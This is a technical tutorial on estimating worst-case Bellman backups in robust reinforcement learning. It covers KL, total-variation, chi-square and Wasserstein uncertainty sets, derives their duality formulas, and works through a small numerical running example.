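# Estimating worst-case Bellman backups from samples in continuous state spaces

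## What is a worst-case Bellman backup, and what makes it hard to estimate?

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns to choose actions that earn as much reward as possible over time. Many reinforcement learning algorithms repeat a calculation called the Bellman backup, which sets the value of an action to its immediate reward plus the average value of the states it leads to. That average depends on how the environment behaves, and an agent trained in one environment may have to work in another. *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Offline Data* (Panaganti, Xu and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a mobile robot whose real mass, friction, sensor noise and action delay differ from the simulator's settings. Robust reinforcement learning uses a worst-case Bellman backup, which replaces the average with the lowest average over a set of possible environments, although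 the agent usually has data from only one of them.

### The ordinary backup

The standard model is the Markov decision process. It consists of states, actions, a reward r(s, a), a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, and a probability distribution over the next state s′ for each state s and action a. This distribution depends only on the current state and action. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. Its value function V(s) is the expected sum of rewards from state s onward, with a reward t steps later multiplied by γ^t. Its Q-function Q(s, a) is the same sum for an agent that takes action a first and follows the policy afterwards. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, neither function can exceed 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 for γ = 0.99.

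A Bellman backup takes a current guess Q of the best achievable values and returns a new one. With p for the next-state distribution of the pair (s, a), and E_p for an average under p, the new value is

r(s, a) + γ E_p[V(s′)], where V(s′) = max_b Q(s′, b).

An agent can estimate this without knowing p by computing the sampled target r + γ max_b Q(s′, b) from a single observed transition. Jiao and Li (2025) state in *Provably Efficient Q-learning for Robust Reinforcement Learning* that ordinary Q-learning works because this target is an unbiased estimate of the backup. Individual targets vary widely, but their average over many transitions from the same state-action pair converges to the backup.

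In our running example, the state space is the interval [0, 10]. From one state-action pair, the next state is 10 with probability 0.5, 6 with probability 0.4 and 0 with probability 0.1. Each state's value equals its position. Leaving out reward and discount, the ordinary backup is 0.5 × 10 + 0.4 × 6 + 0.1 × 0 = 7.4. Each sampled target is 10, 6 or 0, and the average of many such targets approaches 7.4.

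### The robust backup

Call the distribution p that generated the data the nominal model. The uncertainty set P(s, a) contains every distribution q whose distance from p is at most ρ, so it is a ball around p, and ρ is its radius. The robust backup is

r(s, a) + γ × (the minimum of E_q[V(s′)] over all q in P(s, a)).

The search for the worst q is called the inner minimization. When ρ = 0, the set contains only p, and the formula reduces to the ordinary backup.

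*Robust Dynamic Programming* (Iyengar, 2005) and *Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices* (Nilim and El Ghaoui, 2005) laid the foundations for this calculation. Both model an adversary who picks the transition distributions to hurt the agent. The theory requires a condition that Iyengar calls rectangularity. In the form used here, every state-action pair has its own ball, and the adversary's choice at one pair does not limit its choice at any other. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) shows that without this condition, the adversary may be unable to minimize state by state. For example, if one unknown parameter governs the transitions out of two states, the setting that is worst from one state may be the best from the other. For general uncertainty sets, even computing the worst-case return of a fixed policy can be NP-hard, so an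 efficient algorithm for it is unlikely to exist.

Rectangularity can make the robust value lower than any physically consistent change would produce. For example, a real robot has one friction coefficient, but a rectangular set lets friction be high in one state and low in the next. Iyengar raises a related concern that the adversary may pick a different distribution each time the agent returns to the same state-action pair, although many real environments are fixed and merely unknown. Iyengar proved that this freedom doesn't change the worst-case value if the agent's policy is stationary, meaning that it uses the same rule at every time step.

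Like the ordinary backup, the robust backup is a contraction, meaning that applying it to two guesses leaves them at most γ times as far apart. To see why, suppose two Q-functions differ by at most c everywhere. Their value functions V and V′ then also differ by at most c. Let q be the distribution that minimizes the average of V′. The minimum for V is at most E_q[V], which is at most E_q[V′] + c, or the minimum for V′ plus c. Swapping the two functions gives the same bound in the other direction, and the discount turns c into γc. Repeated robust backups therefore converge to a single Q-function from any starting guess. With γ = 0.9, fifty exact rounds shrink the initial error to about half a percent of its size. Grand-Clément points out that contraction does not require rectangularity. Rectangularity ensures that the limit is the best worst-case return the agent can secure.

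### Distances between distributions

The shape of the ball depends on the distance. Four are in common use, written here for distributions with finitely many outcomes (integrals replace the sums for densities):

- The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is the sum of q log(q/p), the average log-likelihood ratio under q. It is infinite as soon as q gives probability to a state that p rules out.
- Total variation is half the L1 distance, that is, half the sum of |q − p|. It equals the amount of probability that has to move to turn p into q.
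- The chi-square divergence is the sum of (q − p)²/p, so a change counts for more where p is small.
- The Wasserstein distance is the smallest average distance that probability has to travel to turn p into q. It requires a notion of distance between states, which the other three do not.

KL, total variation and chi-square are φ-divergences, which compare two distributions through the likelihood ratio q/p. The running example shows how differently the four behave. The table gives two changes to the nominal distribution, each moving a probability of 0.1 away from state 10.

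| Change | New mean | Total variation | KL | Chi-square | Wasserstein |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move 0.1 from state 10 to state 0 | 6.4 | 0.1 | 0.049 | 0.12 | 1.0 |
| Move 0.1 from state 10 to state 9 | 7.3 | 0.1 | infinite | infinite | 0.1 |

With ρ = 0.1, a total-variation ball contains both changed distributions, and a chi-square ball contains neither. A KL ball contains only the one that makes state 0 more likely, and a Wasserstein ball contains only the one that puts probability on state 9. A value of ρ is therefore meaningful only together with a choice of distance. The term "KL ball" is still ambiguous because the KL divergence is not symmetric, and Nilim and El Ghaoui treat the two orders of its arguments as separate models of uncertainty.

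### Two meanings of the radius

Authors use ρ for two different purposes, and the estimation problem changes with the purpose.

In much of the early work, the radius guards against sampling error. The agent is deployed in the same environment that produced the data, but it has only an estimate of the transition probabilities. Iyengar therefore builds KL balls as confidence regions around the observed frequencies. For n observations of a state-action pair with m possible next states, the radius is a quantile of the chi-square distribution with m − 1 degrees of freedom, divided by 2n. With the three next states of the running example and 95 percent confidence, the radius is about 0.060 for 50 observations, 0.030 for 100 and 0.0003 for 10,000. *Optimizing Norm-Bounded Weighted Ambiguity Sets for Robust MDPs* (2019) also uses sets that cover the error of a small sample. As data accumulate, such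 a set shrinks toward the true distribution and the robust value approaches the ordinary one.

The other purpose is protection against a changed environment. Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Robust Markov Decision Processes on Continuous State Spaces* that the number of observed transitions does not determine the right radius if deployment brings a new season, a supplier failure or a gap between simulator and reality. Suppose state 0 becomes more likely after deployment, as in the first row of the table, a change with a KL divergence of 0.049. If the observed frequencies match the nominal ones, a confidence region from 50 observations contains the changed distribution and one from 100 observations excludes it, although the extra data have no bearing on whether the change will happen.

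Choosing ρ for this purpose is difficult and requires judgment. Li and colleagues note that in a warehouse model with Poisson customer demand, the same error in the demand rate can correspond to very different KL radii. A rise from 1 to 2 customers per period has a KL divergence of 0.386, while a rise from 100 to 101 has one of 0.005.

From here on, ρ is the radius used to protect against a changed environment. It stays fixed as the sample size n grows, as in *Towards Theoretical Understandings of Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2021), which contrasts a constant radius with one that shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. The target is the robust backup around the true p, and sampling error is an additional problem.

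### Three obstacles to estimation

Every observed next state is drawn from a single model, p, but the robust backup needs an average under the worst q. In the example, the ordinary sampled target averages 7.4 regardless of ρ, so it is too high for any ρ that admits a worse distribution. The agent cannot collect data from every model in the uncertainty set. Importance sampling reweights draws from p to stand in for draws from q, but Panaganti and colleagues point out that it often has high variance, and here the agent does not know q.

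Each state-action pair also has its own inner minimization, whose solution changes whenever the value function changes. In a finite problem, these minimizations take little computation. Nilim and El Ghaoui solve each one by bisection on a single number, in time roughly proportional to the number of states. A continuous space has uncountably many pairs, so, as Li and colleagues observe, an algorithm can neither store all the transition distributions nor evaluate the worst-case backup at every state.

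Finally, in a continuous space the same pair almost never occurs twice. With a few hundred visits to one pair, an agent could form the empirical distribution of next states and search the ball around it. But if the agent visits the pair only once and observes next state 10, the empirical distribution puts all its weight on 10. A KL ball around that distribution contains no other distribution, so the inner minimization returns 10 for every ρ.

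Averaging such results over many draws does not help, because the minimum is not a linear function of p. A simpler nonlinear quantity shows the same effect. The square of the mean next state in the example is 7.4² = 54.76, but the square of a single draw averages 0.5 × 100 + 0.4 × 36 = 64.4. The product of two independent draws from the same pair does average 54.76. This need for a second draw is why the difficulty is called the "double-sampling problem", which *Statistical Complexity of Soft Bellman Residual Minimization* (2025) describes as a central obstacle for methods that minimize squared Bellman errors. *DR-SAC* (2025), which presents a robust algorithm for continuous spaces, reports the same difficulty for KL backups from a fixed dataset and trains a model to generate extra next states.

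### Three kinds of data

How much these obstacles matter depends on how the agent gets its data. A generative model is a simulator that returns as many next states as the agent wants for any chosen state-action pair. The agent can therefore sample the same pair repeatedly, even in a continuous space, but every sample still comes from p. Most of the sharpest theoretical results assume a generative model.

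A single trajectory is one continuous stream of experience under some behaviour policy. The agent cannot revisit a state-action pair at will and has to wait for the trajectory to return to it. In a finite space it eventually will, and the sample size required for Jiao and Li's robust Q-learning algorithm is inversely proportional to how often the rarest pair appears.

An offline dataset is a collection of transitions (s, a, r, s′) that the agent cannot extend. The usual idealization treats the transitions as independent, with each pair (s, a) drawn from some distribution μ and one next state drawn from p for each pair. In a continuous space, the dataset therefore holds about one next state per pair. This is the hardest of the three settings for a robust backup, and the one that logs of past operation typically provide.

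### Fitted Q-iteration

The ordinary backup copes well with one next state per pair, thanks to regression. Ernst, Geurts and Wehenkel (2005), in *Tree-based batch mode reinforcement learning*, gave the method its name, fitted Q-iteration, and treat it as a sequence of supervised learning problems. Start with any function f₀. In round k, compute for every transition in the dataset the target

y_i = r_i + γ max_b f_k(s′_i, b),

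then choose as f_{k+1} the function, from some class such as tree ensembles or neural networks, that minimizes the sum of squared differences between y_i and f(s_i, a_i). Repeat with the new function.

Squared error makes this work because the function that minimizes it in expectation is the conditional mean of the target given the pair, which is the ordinary backup. No pair needs a second visit as long as similar pairs have similar values. In the running example, the dataset may hold a hundred neighbours of the pair, each with a single next state near 10, 6 or 0, and a smooth function fitted to them passes close to 7.4.

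The contraction argument bounds the largest error over all pairs, but least-squares regression controls an average error over the data. Li and colleagues warn that combining a robust backup with such a fit need not give a contraction, and schemes of this type can diverge even with linear functions. A more basic difficulty is that least squares recovers averages under p, while the robust backup is a minimum over other distributions. To use regression, one has to rewrite that minimum in terms of averages under p.

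## How can the worst case over a KL or total-variation ball be computed from nominal samples?

Convex duality replaces the search over distributions with a search over one or two numbers, called dual variables. For each choice of these numbers, the rewritten problem needs only averages under the nominal model p, which we can estimate from samples. The derivations below fix one state-action pair, write V for the next state's value V(s′), and leave out reward and discount. The target is then the minimum of E_q[V] over all q in the ball of radius ρ around p.

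### The KL ball

It helps to charge for divergence first and limit it afterwards. For a price β > 0, consider the quantity

E_q[V] + β KL(q‖p)

over all distributions q. Let Z = E_p[exp(−V/β)], and let q_β be the distribution with weights

q_β(s′) = p(s′) exp(−V(s′)/β) / Z.

Writing out the logarithms gives the identity

E_q[V] + β KL(q‖p) = β KL(q‖q_β) − β log Z.

KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when its two arguments are equal. The left-hand side is therefore smallest at q = q_β, where it equals −β log Z.

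Now bring back the radius. Every q in the ball has a divergence of at most ρ, so its mean E_q[V] is at least −β log Z − βρ. That holds for every price β, and the best of these lower bounds is

sup over β > 0 of { −β log E_p[exp(−V/β)] − βρ }.

This bound is exact. If β is chosen so that the divergence of q_β from p is ρ, then q_β lies in the ball and, by the identity, the mean of V under q_β equals the bound. The worst distribution is therefore an exponential tilt of the nominal one, obtained by multiplying the probability of each next state by exp(−V/β) and normalizing. The same argument works for densities.

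*A Finite Sample Complexity Bound for Distributionally Robust Q-learning* (Wang, Si and colleagues, 2023) bases its robust backup on this formula, which it credits to Hu and Hong (2013). The formula requires the average of exp(tV) to be finite for t near zero, which always holds when values are bounded. The paper also lets the reward distribution vary in a KL ball, which adds a second supremum of the same form.

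In the running example, the next state is 10, 6 or 0 with probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. With ρ = 0.1, the expression in braces is 5.47 at β = 4 and 5.48 at β = 16. Its maximum is about 5.91, at β ≈ 7.9. At that β, the tilt multiplies the three probabilities by 0.66, 1.09 and 2.34, which gives weights of about 0.33, 0.44 and 0.23. The mean under these weights is also 5.91, compared with 7.4 under the nominal model.

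If a search stops at the wrong β, the result can only be too low, provided the averages under p are exact. In the example, the result is also fairly insensitive to β, since halving or doubling β lowers it by less than 0.5.

*Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Smirnova, Dohmatob and Mary, 2019) derives the same tilt for a KL ball around a policy's action probabilities, where the worst policy takes low-value actions more often. The paper describes two limits that also apply to transitions. As the radius shrinks to zero, β goes to infinity and the tilt disappears. As the radius grows, β falls towards zero and the weight concentrates on the worst outcomes.

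The example reaches the second limit at a finite radius. A distribution that puts all its weight on state 0 has a KL divergence from p of log(1/0.1), or about 2.3, so the worst mean is 0 for any larger ρ. The worst mean can never fall below the lowest value possible under p, because a KL ball excludes any distribution that adds a new next state. Every KL worst case is therefore a worst-case reweighting, which is a distribution that changes the weights of the existing next states without adding new ones.

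For small radii, the worst mean is roughly the nominal mean minus √(2ρ Var(V)). The variance in the example is 9.64, so at ρ = 0.1 the approximation gives 6.01, close to the exact 5.91. Because of the square root, halving a small radius shrinks the gap between the nominal and worst means by only about 30 percent.

### The total-variation ball

For total variation, the worst distribution can be written down directly, without duality. The radius ρ is the amount of probability that may move, and the mean falls most when that probability moves from the best next states to the worst one. With ρ = 0.2, moving 0.2 from the state with value 10 to the state with value 0 gives weights of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3 on the values 10, 6 and 0. The mean is then 0.3 × 10 + 0.4 × 6 = 5.4.

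To construct the worst case, one removes probability from the next state with the highest value, then from the second highest, and so on, until the removed total reaches ρ or only lowest-value states are left. All the removed probability then goes to a state where V is lowest. Wang (2026), in *Breaking the Joint Action Space Dependence in Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, proves that this procedure is optimal in general. The state that receives the probability may be anywhere in the state space, including where p gives no probability, so the result need not be a worst-case reweighting.

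The worst mean over a total-variation ball can be much lower if probability can move to states that have none under p. Suppose that p gives probability 0.5 each to states with values 10 and 6 and none to a state with value 0. With ρ = 0.2, the worst case moves probability 0.2 from the state with value 10 to the state with value 0, which gives a mean of 0.3 × 10 + 0.5 × 6 = 6. If that probability could move only to the state with value 6, the worst mean would be 7.2.

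To turn the recipe into averages under p, suppose first that the lowest value in the state space is 0. Pick a threshold α ≥ 0 and clip V at α, replacing it with min(V, α). Clipping can only lower a mean. The clipped value also lies between 0 and α, so moving probability ρ can reduce its mean by at most ρα. Every q in the ball therefore satisfies

E_q[V] ≥ E_q[min(V, α)] ≥ E_p[min(V, α)] − ρα.

Maximizing the right-hand side over α gives the worst mean exactly:

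max over α ≥ 0 of { E_p[min(V, α)] − ρα }.

Clipping loses nothing when α is the value at which the recipe stops removing probability. The worst distribution has no probability above α, so clipping at α doesn't change its mean. The moved probability, ρ in total, had a clipped value of α and now has a value of 0, so moving it lowers the clipped mean by exactly ρα.

In the example with ρ = 0.2, the expression is 4.2 at α = 6, 4.8 at α = 8, 5.4 at α = 10 and 5.0 at α = 12. The maximum, 5.4, equals the value from the direct construction.

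Wang also gives a version without maximization. The mean of a non-negative quantity is the area under its tail probabilities, and the worst distribution lowers each tail probability p{V > τ} by ρ, or to zero if it is smaller than ρ. The nominal tail probability is 0.9 between τ = 0 and τ = 6, and 0.5 between 6 and 10. Subtracting ρ = 0.2 from each gives an area of 0.7 × 6 + 0.3 × 4 = 5.4, as before.

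Robust fitted Q-iteration, the algorithm of Panaganti and colleagues for offline data, uses the same dual in another arrangement. Write (x)₊ for the larger of x and 0. Since min(V, η) = η − (η − V)₊, the worst mean equals

−min over η of { E_p[(η − V)₊] − (1 − ρ)η }.

At η = 10, the first term is 0.4 × 4 + 0.1 × 10 = 2.6, and the second is 0.8 × 10 = 8, so the result is −(2.6 − 8) = 5.4. Only the name of the threshold has changed, from α to η.

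If the lowest value V_min is not 0, the expression in braces becomes E_p[(η − V)₊] − η + ρ(η − V_min)₊. V_min is the minimum over the whole state space, so it may be impossible to estimate from samples of p. Panaganti and colleagues fix V_min at 0 by assuming a fail-state, which is an absorbing state with zero reward, such as when a robot has fallen and cannot get up.

### The dual variable as a quantile

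If the next-state value V has a continuous distribution, the optimal dual variable η is its (1 − ρ)-quantile. The derivative of E_p[(η − V)₊] − (1 − ρ)η with respect to η is the probability that V is below η, minus (1 − ρ). This is zero when a fraction 1 − ρ of next states have values below η.

In the example with ρ = 0.2, the clipping level is the 0.8-quantile, which is 10. With ρ = 0.6, it is the 0.4-quantile, which is 6, and the clipping form gives a worst mean of 5.4 − 0.6 × 6 = 1.8. The direct construction gives the same mean, since it removes all of the 0.5 probability at state 10 and another 0.1 from state 6, which leaves 0.3 × 6 = 1.8.

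The worst case depends on a high quantile because the worst-case distribution removes probability from the outcomes above it, leaving the worst fraction 1 − ρ of nominal outcomes. When V_min = 0, the worst-case mean is 1 − ρ times the average over that fraction. This average is known in finance as the conditional value at risk.

There is a standard way to fit quantiles from data, called quantile regression. Its loss for the quantile at level 1 − ρ charges ρ for each unit by which the guess η exceeds the observed V, and 1 − ρ for each unit by which it falls short. A little algebra shows that this loss equals

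(η − V)₊ − (1 − ρ)η + (1 − ρ)V.

Apart from the last term, which does not depend on η, this is the expression that robust fitted Q-iteration minimizes, so the algorithm's dual step is a quantile regression on next-state values. With ρ = 0.2, for example, overestimating a next-state value by one unit gives a loss of 0.2, and underestimating it by one unit gives a loss of 0.8.

Reading η as a quantile of V also narrows the search for it. Panaganti and colleagues let η range from 0 to 2/(ρ(1 − γ)), which is 2,000 for γ = 0.99 and ρ = 0.1. But a quantile of V cannot exceed the largest possible value, 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 here. If the lowest value is known to be 0, no η above 100 can improve the result.

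Quantiles are not always unique. At ρ = 0.5, every threshold between 6 and 10 gives the same worst mean, 2.4, so two fitted thresholds can differ widely and still give the same backup. Where V has a density, the objective is flat at the optimum, so a small error in the quantile causes only a second-order error in the backup.

### One formula for all φ-divergences

KL, total variation and chi-square are all φ-divergences, so one derivation covers them all. A φ-divergence has the form E_p[φ(q/p)] for a convex function φ with φ(1) = 0. KL uses φ(t) = t log t, total variation uses |t − 1|/2, and chi-square uses (t − 1)².

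Let t(s′) = q(s′)/p(s′) be the likelihood ratio. It must satisfy two constraints: its divergence may not exceed ρ, and its average under p must be 1, so that q is a probability distribution. Attach a price λ to the first constraint and a multiplier η to the second. The problem becomes to minimize

E_p[tV + λφ(t) − ηt] + η − λρ

over t ≥ 0, and this splits into a separate minimization for each next state. The standard name for the solution involves the convex conjugate φ\*(x), defined as the largest value of xt − φ(t) over t ≥ 0. The minimum at each next state is −λφ\*((η − V)/λ), so the worst mean is

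sup over λ > 0 and η of { η − λρ − λ E_p[φ\*((η − V)/λ)] }.

Panaganti and colleagues take this result from the literature on distributionally robust optimization, which studies the same worst cases for ordinary loss functions, and specialize it to total variation. In that case, the conjugate φ\*(x) is −1/2 for x below −1/2, x between −1/2 and 1/2, and infinite above 1/2. Because it is infinite above 1/2, λ must be at least the gap between a shifted η and V_min. The best λ equals that gap, which eliminates one of the two dual variables and leaves the formula with a single threshold.

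A likelihood ratio q/p can describe only distributions q that stay within the support of p. This covers the whole ball for KL and chi-square, because φ grows faster than linearly and any probability outside the support makes the divergence infinite. For total variation, φ grows at the finite rate 1/2, so each unit of probability outside the support adds only 1/2 to the divergence, and the ball includes distributions that put some probability there. The formula then holds only if the conjugate is finite at the value of every state in the space, which is why V_min is taken over the whole space.

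For chi-square, the conjugate is (x/2 + 1)₊² − 1. Maximizing over λ by hand leaves one dual variable:

sup over η of { η − √(1 + ρ) × √(E_p[(η − V)₊²]) }.

The worst distribution has weights proportional to p(s′)(η − V(s′))₊, so the tilt is linear in V, whereas the KL tilt is exponential. If all the weights are positive, the worst mean is the nominal mean minus √(ρ × variance of V). In the example with ρ = 0.1, this is 7.4 − √0.964, or about 6.42.

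The table compares the worst distributions at ρ = 0.1. The radii are on different scales, so the shapes of the distributions are more informative than the sizes of the losses.

| Ball, ρ = 0.1 | Weight on 10 | Weight on 6 | Weight on 0 | Worst mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (nominal model) | 0.500 | 0.400 | 0.100 | 7.40 |
| KL | 0.329 | 0.437 | 0.234 | 5.91 |
| Chi-square | 0.368 | 0.457 | 0.175 | 6.42 |
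| Total variation | 0.400 | 0.400 | 0.200 | 6.40 |

KL and chi-square raise the weight of state 6, whose value is below the nominal mean, while total variation leaves its weight unchanged. The worst-case shift under total variation depends only on the top of the distribution and the single lowest value, so swapping the probabilities of two middling outcomes would not change it.

### Using one next state per pair

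The duals contain only averages under p, but this alone does not make the KL dual easy to estimate from an offline dataset with one next state per state-action pair, because the KL dual takes the logarithm of an average. With a single next state, the average of exp(−V/β) is exp(−V/β) itself, and −β times its logarithm is V, so the tilt disappears. In the example, averaging these single-state results at the optimal β and subtracting βρ gives 7.4 − 0.79 = 6.61 instead of 5.91.

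An extra dual variable removes the logarithm. For any fixed β,

−β log E_p[exp(−V/β)] = sup over η of { η − β(E_p[exp((η − V)/β)] − 1) }.

This follows from setting the derivative of the right-hand side to zero, which requires exp((η − V)/β) to have mean 1 under p and so gives η = −β log E_p[exp(−V/β)]. The term in the inner brackets is then zero, so the right-hand side equals η. The formula is the general φ-divergence dual for KL, with η shifted by β. Panaganti, Wierman and Mazumdar (2024) derive the unshifted form, with φ\*(x) = exp(x − 1), in *Model-Free Robust φ-Divergence Reinforcement Learning Using Both Offline and Online Data*.

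The right-hand side is linear in the expectation, meaning that for fixed β and η it is the plain average of a number computed from one next state:

η − β(exp((η − V)/β) − 1) − βρ.

At the optimum of the example, β is about 7.88 and η is about 6.70. This target is about 8.61 when the next state's value is 10, 5.18 when it is 6 and −4.65 when it is 0. Their average under the nominal probabilities is 5.91. The factor exp((η − V)/β) takes the values 0.66, 1.09 and 2.34, which are the same likelihood ratios as before, so η normalizes the tilted weights to sum to one.

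The total-variation dual needs no such repair because it is already linear in the expectation. At ρ = 0.2 and α = 10, the target min(V, α) − ρα is 8, 4 or −2, with an average of 5.4. With the correct dual variables, regression on such targets recovers the robust backup, just as ordinary fitted Q-iteration recovers the ordinary one.

The qualification about the dual variables is necessary because, as Wang shows, no fixed function of a single next state has the total-variation backup as its expected value for every p. For example, with two states of values 0 and 1 and ρ = 0.5, the backup is 0 if p always leads to the first state and 0.5 if it always leads to the second. A function that is correct in both cases must return 0 for the first state and 0.5 for the second. If p instead leads to each state with probability 0.5, the function's expected value is 0.25, but the true backup is 0 because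 the adversary can move all the probability on the second state to the first.

This argument doesn't apply to the dual target because its dual variables depend on p. The target can use information about the shape of the next-state distribution, beyond one sample, only through these variables. An algorithm for a continuous space can get that information from neighbouring state-action pairs by fitting a dual function of state and action. The linear form makes this possible because the algorithm can average one term per transition over the whole dataset and optimize the result. The KL objective is also jointly concave in β and η, so for any single pair, every local maximum is global.

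The drawback of linearity in the KL case is that the exponential can be huge when next-state values vary by much more than β. In the 2024 paper, Panaganti and colleagues bound the size of the corresponding expression by β(exp(V_max/β) − 1), where V_max is the largest possible value. With V_max = 100 and β = 10, this bound is about 220,000, although the backup itself lies between 0 and 100. Rare next states of low value can therefore dominate the sample average. If α is at most V_max, the total-variation target stays between −ρV_max and V_max, so its sample average is much more stable.

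### A fixed price instead of a radius

Both KL derivations above contain a penalized problem, in which divergence costs β per unit and nothing limits it. One can stop there and make the price part of the model. The penalized backup replaces the minimum over a ball with

minimum over q of { E_q[V] + λ D(q, p) },

where D is the divergence and λ is now a constant that the designer chooses. A high price means little robustness and a low price means a lot, so λ runs in the opposite direction to ρ. The 2024 paper by Panaganti and colleagues adopts this version for φ-divergences, and its backup is still a contraction.

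Penalizing the divergence instead of constraining it removes one dual variable. For KL, the penalized worst-case value is −λ log E_p[exp(−V/λ)] with λ known, and the linear form requires a search only over η. An algorithm could even fit the average of exp(−V/λ) by ordinary least squares and then take the logarithm, although the exponential's wide range remains a difficulty.

For total variation with V_min = 0, the penalized worst-case value is E_p[min(V, λ)], so no dual search is necessary. Panaganti and colleagues reduce the penalized problem to minimizing E_p[(η − V)₊] − η over η between 0 and λ, and they fit a dual function to find the best η. This expression never increases as η grows, so η = λ is always a solution, which gives the formula above.

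That formula also shows how the penalty and radius models differ. With a penalty of λ = 8 per unit of probability moved in the example, moving a unit from state 10 to state 0 lowers the mean by 10 and adds a penalty of 8, so the adversary moves all the probability at state 10. Moving a unit from state 6 lowers the mean by only 6, so the adversary leaves that probability in place. The penalized value is 0.5 × 8 + 0.4 × 6 = 6.4. If λ is above 10, the adversary moves nothing and the backup is the ordinary 7.4. With a radius, the adversary always moves the permitted amount if doing so lowers the mean.

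The worst-case mean over a ball of radius ρ is the supremum, over the penalty coefficient λ, of the penalized value minus λρ. For total variation this is the clipping formula, with the threshold α playing the role of λ. Panaganti and colleagues call the penalized model an equivalent form of the constrained one. For a single state-action pair and a single value function, a suitable λ recovers the worst case over a given ball, but using one λ for all pairs does not correspond to using one radius.

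For example, at a KL penalty coefficient of 7.88, the worst distribution in the running example has a divergence of 0.1. For another state-action pair with the same probabilities but half the values (5, 3 and 0), the same coefficient gives a divergence of only 0.022. The penalized model protects more strongly where the next state matters more, and hardly at all where all next states are about equally good. Whether that is desirable depends on the source of the change. If friction may differ by a certain amount everywhere, a fixed radius describes the change better, because the size of the physical change doesn't depend on the values.

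The value that a penalized backup returns includes the penalty, so it is higher than the mean under the worst distribution. In the running example, with a penalty weight of λ = 7.88, the backup returns 6.70, while that mean is 5.91. A policy's penalized value still gives a lower bound on its return for every radius ρ. If every transition distribution of the real environment lies within ρ of the nominal one, the policy's return there is at least its penalized value minus γλρ/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.9, λ = 10 and ρ = 0.1, the subtracted term is 9. This bound is generally looser than the one from a backup designed for that radius.

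## How does the Wasserstein worst case differ, and how is it computed?

In a Wasserstein ball, the adversary can move a next state to a nearby state outside the support of p, and longer moves use up more of the radius. The worst case therefore depends on the values of V around the sampled states as well as at them. Duality still reduces the search over distributions to a search over one number, but each term in the sample average now requires its own search over states.

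### The dual

The cost of moving one unit of probability from s′ to y is c(s′, y), which for now is the distance between the two states. A distribution q lies in the ball if some transport plan turns p into q at an average cost of at most ρ.

As with KL, start with a price, here λ ≥ 0 per unit of transport. For any q in the ball, averaging over its transport plan gives

E_q[V] = E[V(y) + λc(s′, y)] − λE[c(s′, y)].

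The last term subtracts at most λρ. The first average is smallest if every s′ goes to the y that minimizes V(y) + λc(s′, y). Every λ therefore gives a lower bound on the worst mean, and the best of these bounds is

sup over λ ≥ 0 of { E_p[inf over y of {V(y) + λc(s′, y)}] − λρ }.

The bound is exact. As λ rises, the minimizing moves become shorter. If their average transport cost equals ρ at some λ, making those moves gives a distribution in the ball whose mean equals the bound. If the average cost instead jumps from above ρ to below it at some λ, a next state has two equally good destinations at that λ, and splitting its probability between them brings the average cost to exactly ρ. If the average cost is below ρ even at λ = 0, the best λ is 0 and the worst-case mean is the lowest value in the state space.

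*Robust Actor–Critic Learning under Transport and Divergence Uncertainty* (Huang, Kang and colleagues, 2026) gives this formula for any continuous V on a bounded cube of states, however steep V is. It also limits the search for λ to at most B/ρ when values lie between 0 and B, because any larger λ makes the expression negative, while λ = 0 gives at least 0.

The designer has to choose the cost c. *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, describes the metric as encoding which perturbations are plausible. If a state combines a position in metres with a speed in metres per second, the designer has to decide how many metres count as much as one metre per second. Neufeld and Sester (2022), in *Robust Q-learning Algorithm for Markov Decision Processes under Wasserstein Uncertainty*, also treat states that contain the recent history of a time series. For these states, they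 make the cost infinite for any move that alters the past, so only the newest entry can change. Their cost may also be a power of the distance, such as its square, and the same power of ρ then replaces ρ in the dual.

### Values at states nobody sampled

In the running example, with probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 on states 10, 6 and 0, let ρ = 0.5 and c(x, y) = |x − y|, and suppose first that V(x) = x everywhere. Moving a state one unit towards 0 lowers its value by one, so the worst mean is 7.4 − 0.5 = 6.9. The dual gives the same value. For λ ≥ 1, the penalty for moving a state is at least as large as the drop in value, so the states stay where they are and the dual expression is 7.4 − 0.5λ. For λ < 1, the penalty is smaller than the drop, so every next state moves to 0 and the expression is 6.9λ. The maximum is 6.9, at λ = 1.

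Now let V drop to 0 for every x below 5, as if there were a ledge at 5. The three sampled values and the nominal mean of 7.4 stay the same, but state 6 is now one unit away from losing all its value. The adversary moves its whole probability of 0.4 to just below 5, which uses 0.4 of the radius and lowers the mean by 2.4. The remaining 0.1 is enough to move a probability of 0.02 from state 10 over a distance of 5, which lowers the mean by another 0.2. The worst value is 4.8. (Because V jumps at 5, the adversary can come as close to 4.8 as it likes without quite reaching it.)

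In the dual, the optimal multiplier is λ = 2. The inner search then returns 10 for state 10 (where moving and staying are equally good), 2 for state 6 and 0 for state 0. These average 5.8, and subtracting λρ = 1 leaves 4.8.

The ledge does not change the KL or total-variation worst case, because the sampled values and the lowest value in the space stay the same. Under Wasserstein, two value functions that agree on every sample can have worst-case means of 6.9 and 4.8, so no amount of data from p is enough to estimate the worst case unless V is also accurate at states that were never sampled.

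According to *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Stochastic Control* (Yang, 2018), if the nominal model consists of N equally weighted samples and a worst distribution exists, then some worst distribution moves each sample to a single place, except for at most one sample that it splits in two. In the ledge example, state 10 is the one that splits. Yang puts the ball around the distribution of the random disturbance that drives the system, such as a gust of wind, instead of around the distribution of the next state. The system's dynamics can therefore produce every displaced next state, whereas a ball in state space may include a jump in position that no force could cause.

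### The Lipschitz shortcut

A function V has Lipschitz constant L if L is the smallest number for which |V(x) − V(y)| ≤ L|x − y| always holds. At the price λ = L, no move pays, because the drop in value never exceeds the cost. The inner search then returns V(s′), and the dual expression becomes

E_p[V] − Lρ.

This shortcut needs no search. Since every λ gives a lower bound, the result can be too low but never too high. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2019) proves the same bound for general loss functions, with the signs reversed because losses are minimized.

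With V(x) = x, the Lipschitz constant is 1 and the shortcut gives the exact answer, 6.9. It stays exact only while the adversary can lower the mean by ρ without moving any probability outside [0, 10]. At ρ = 8 the shortcut gives −0.6, although no distribution on [0, 10] has a mean below 0.

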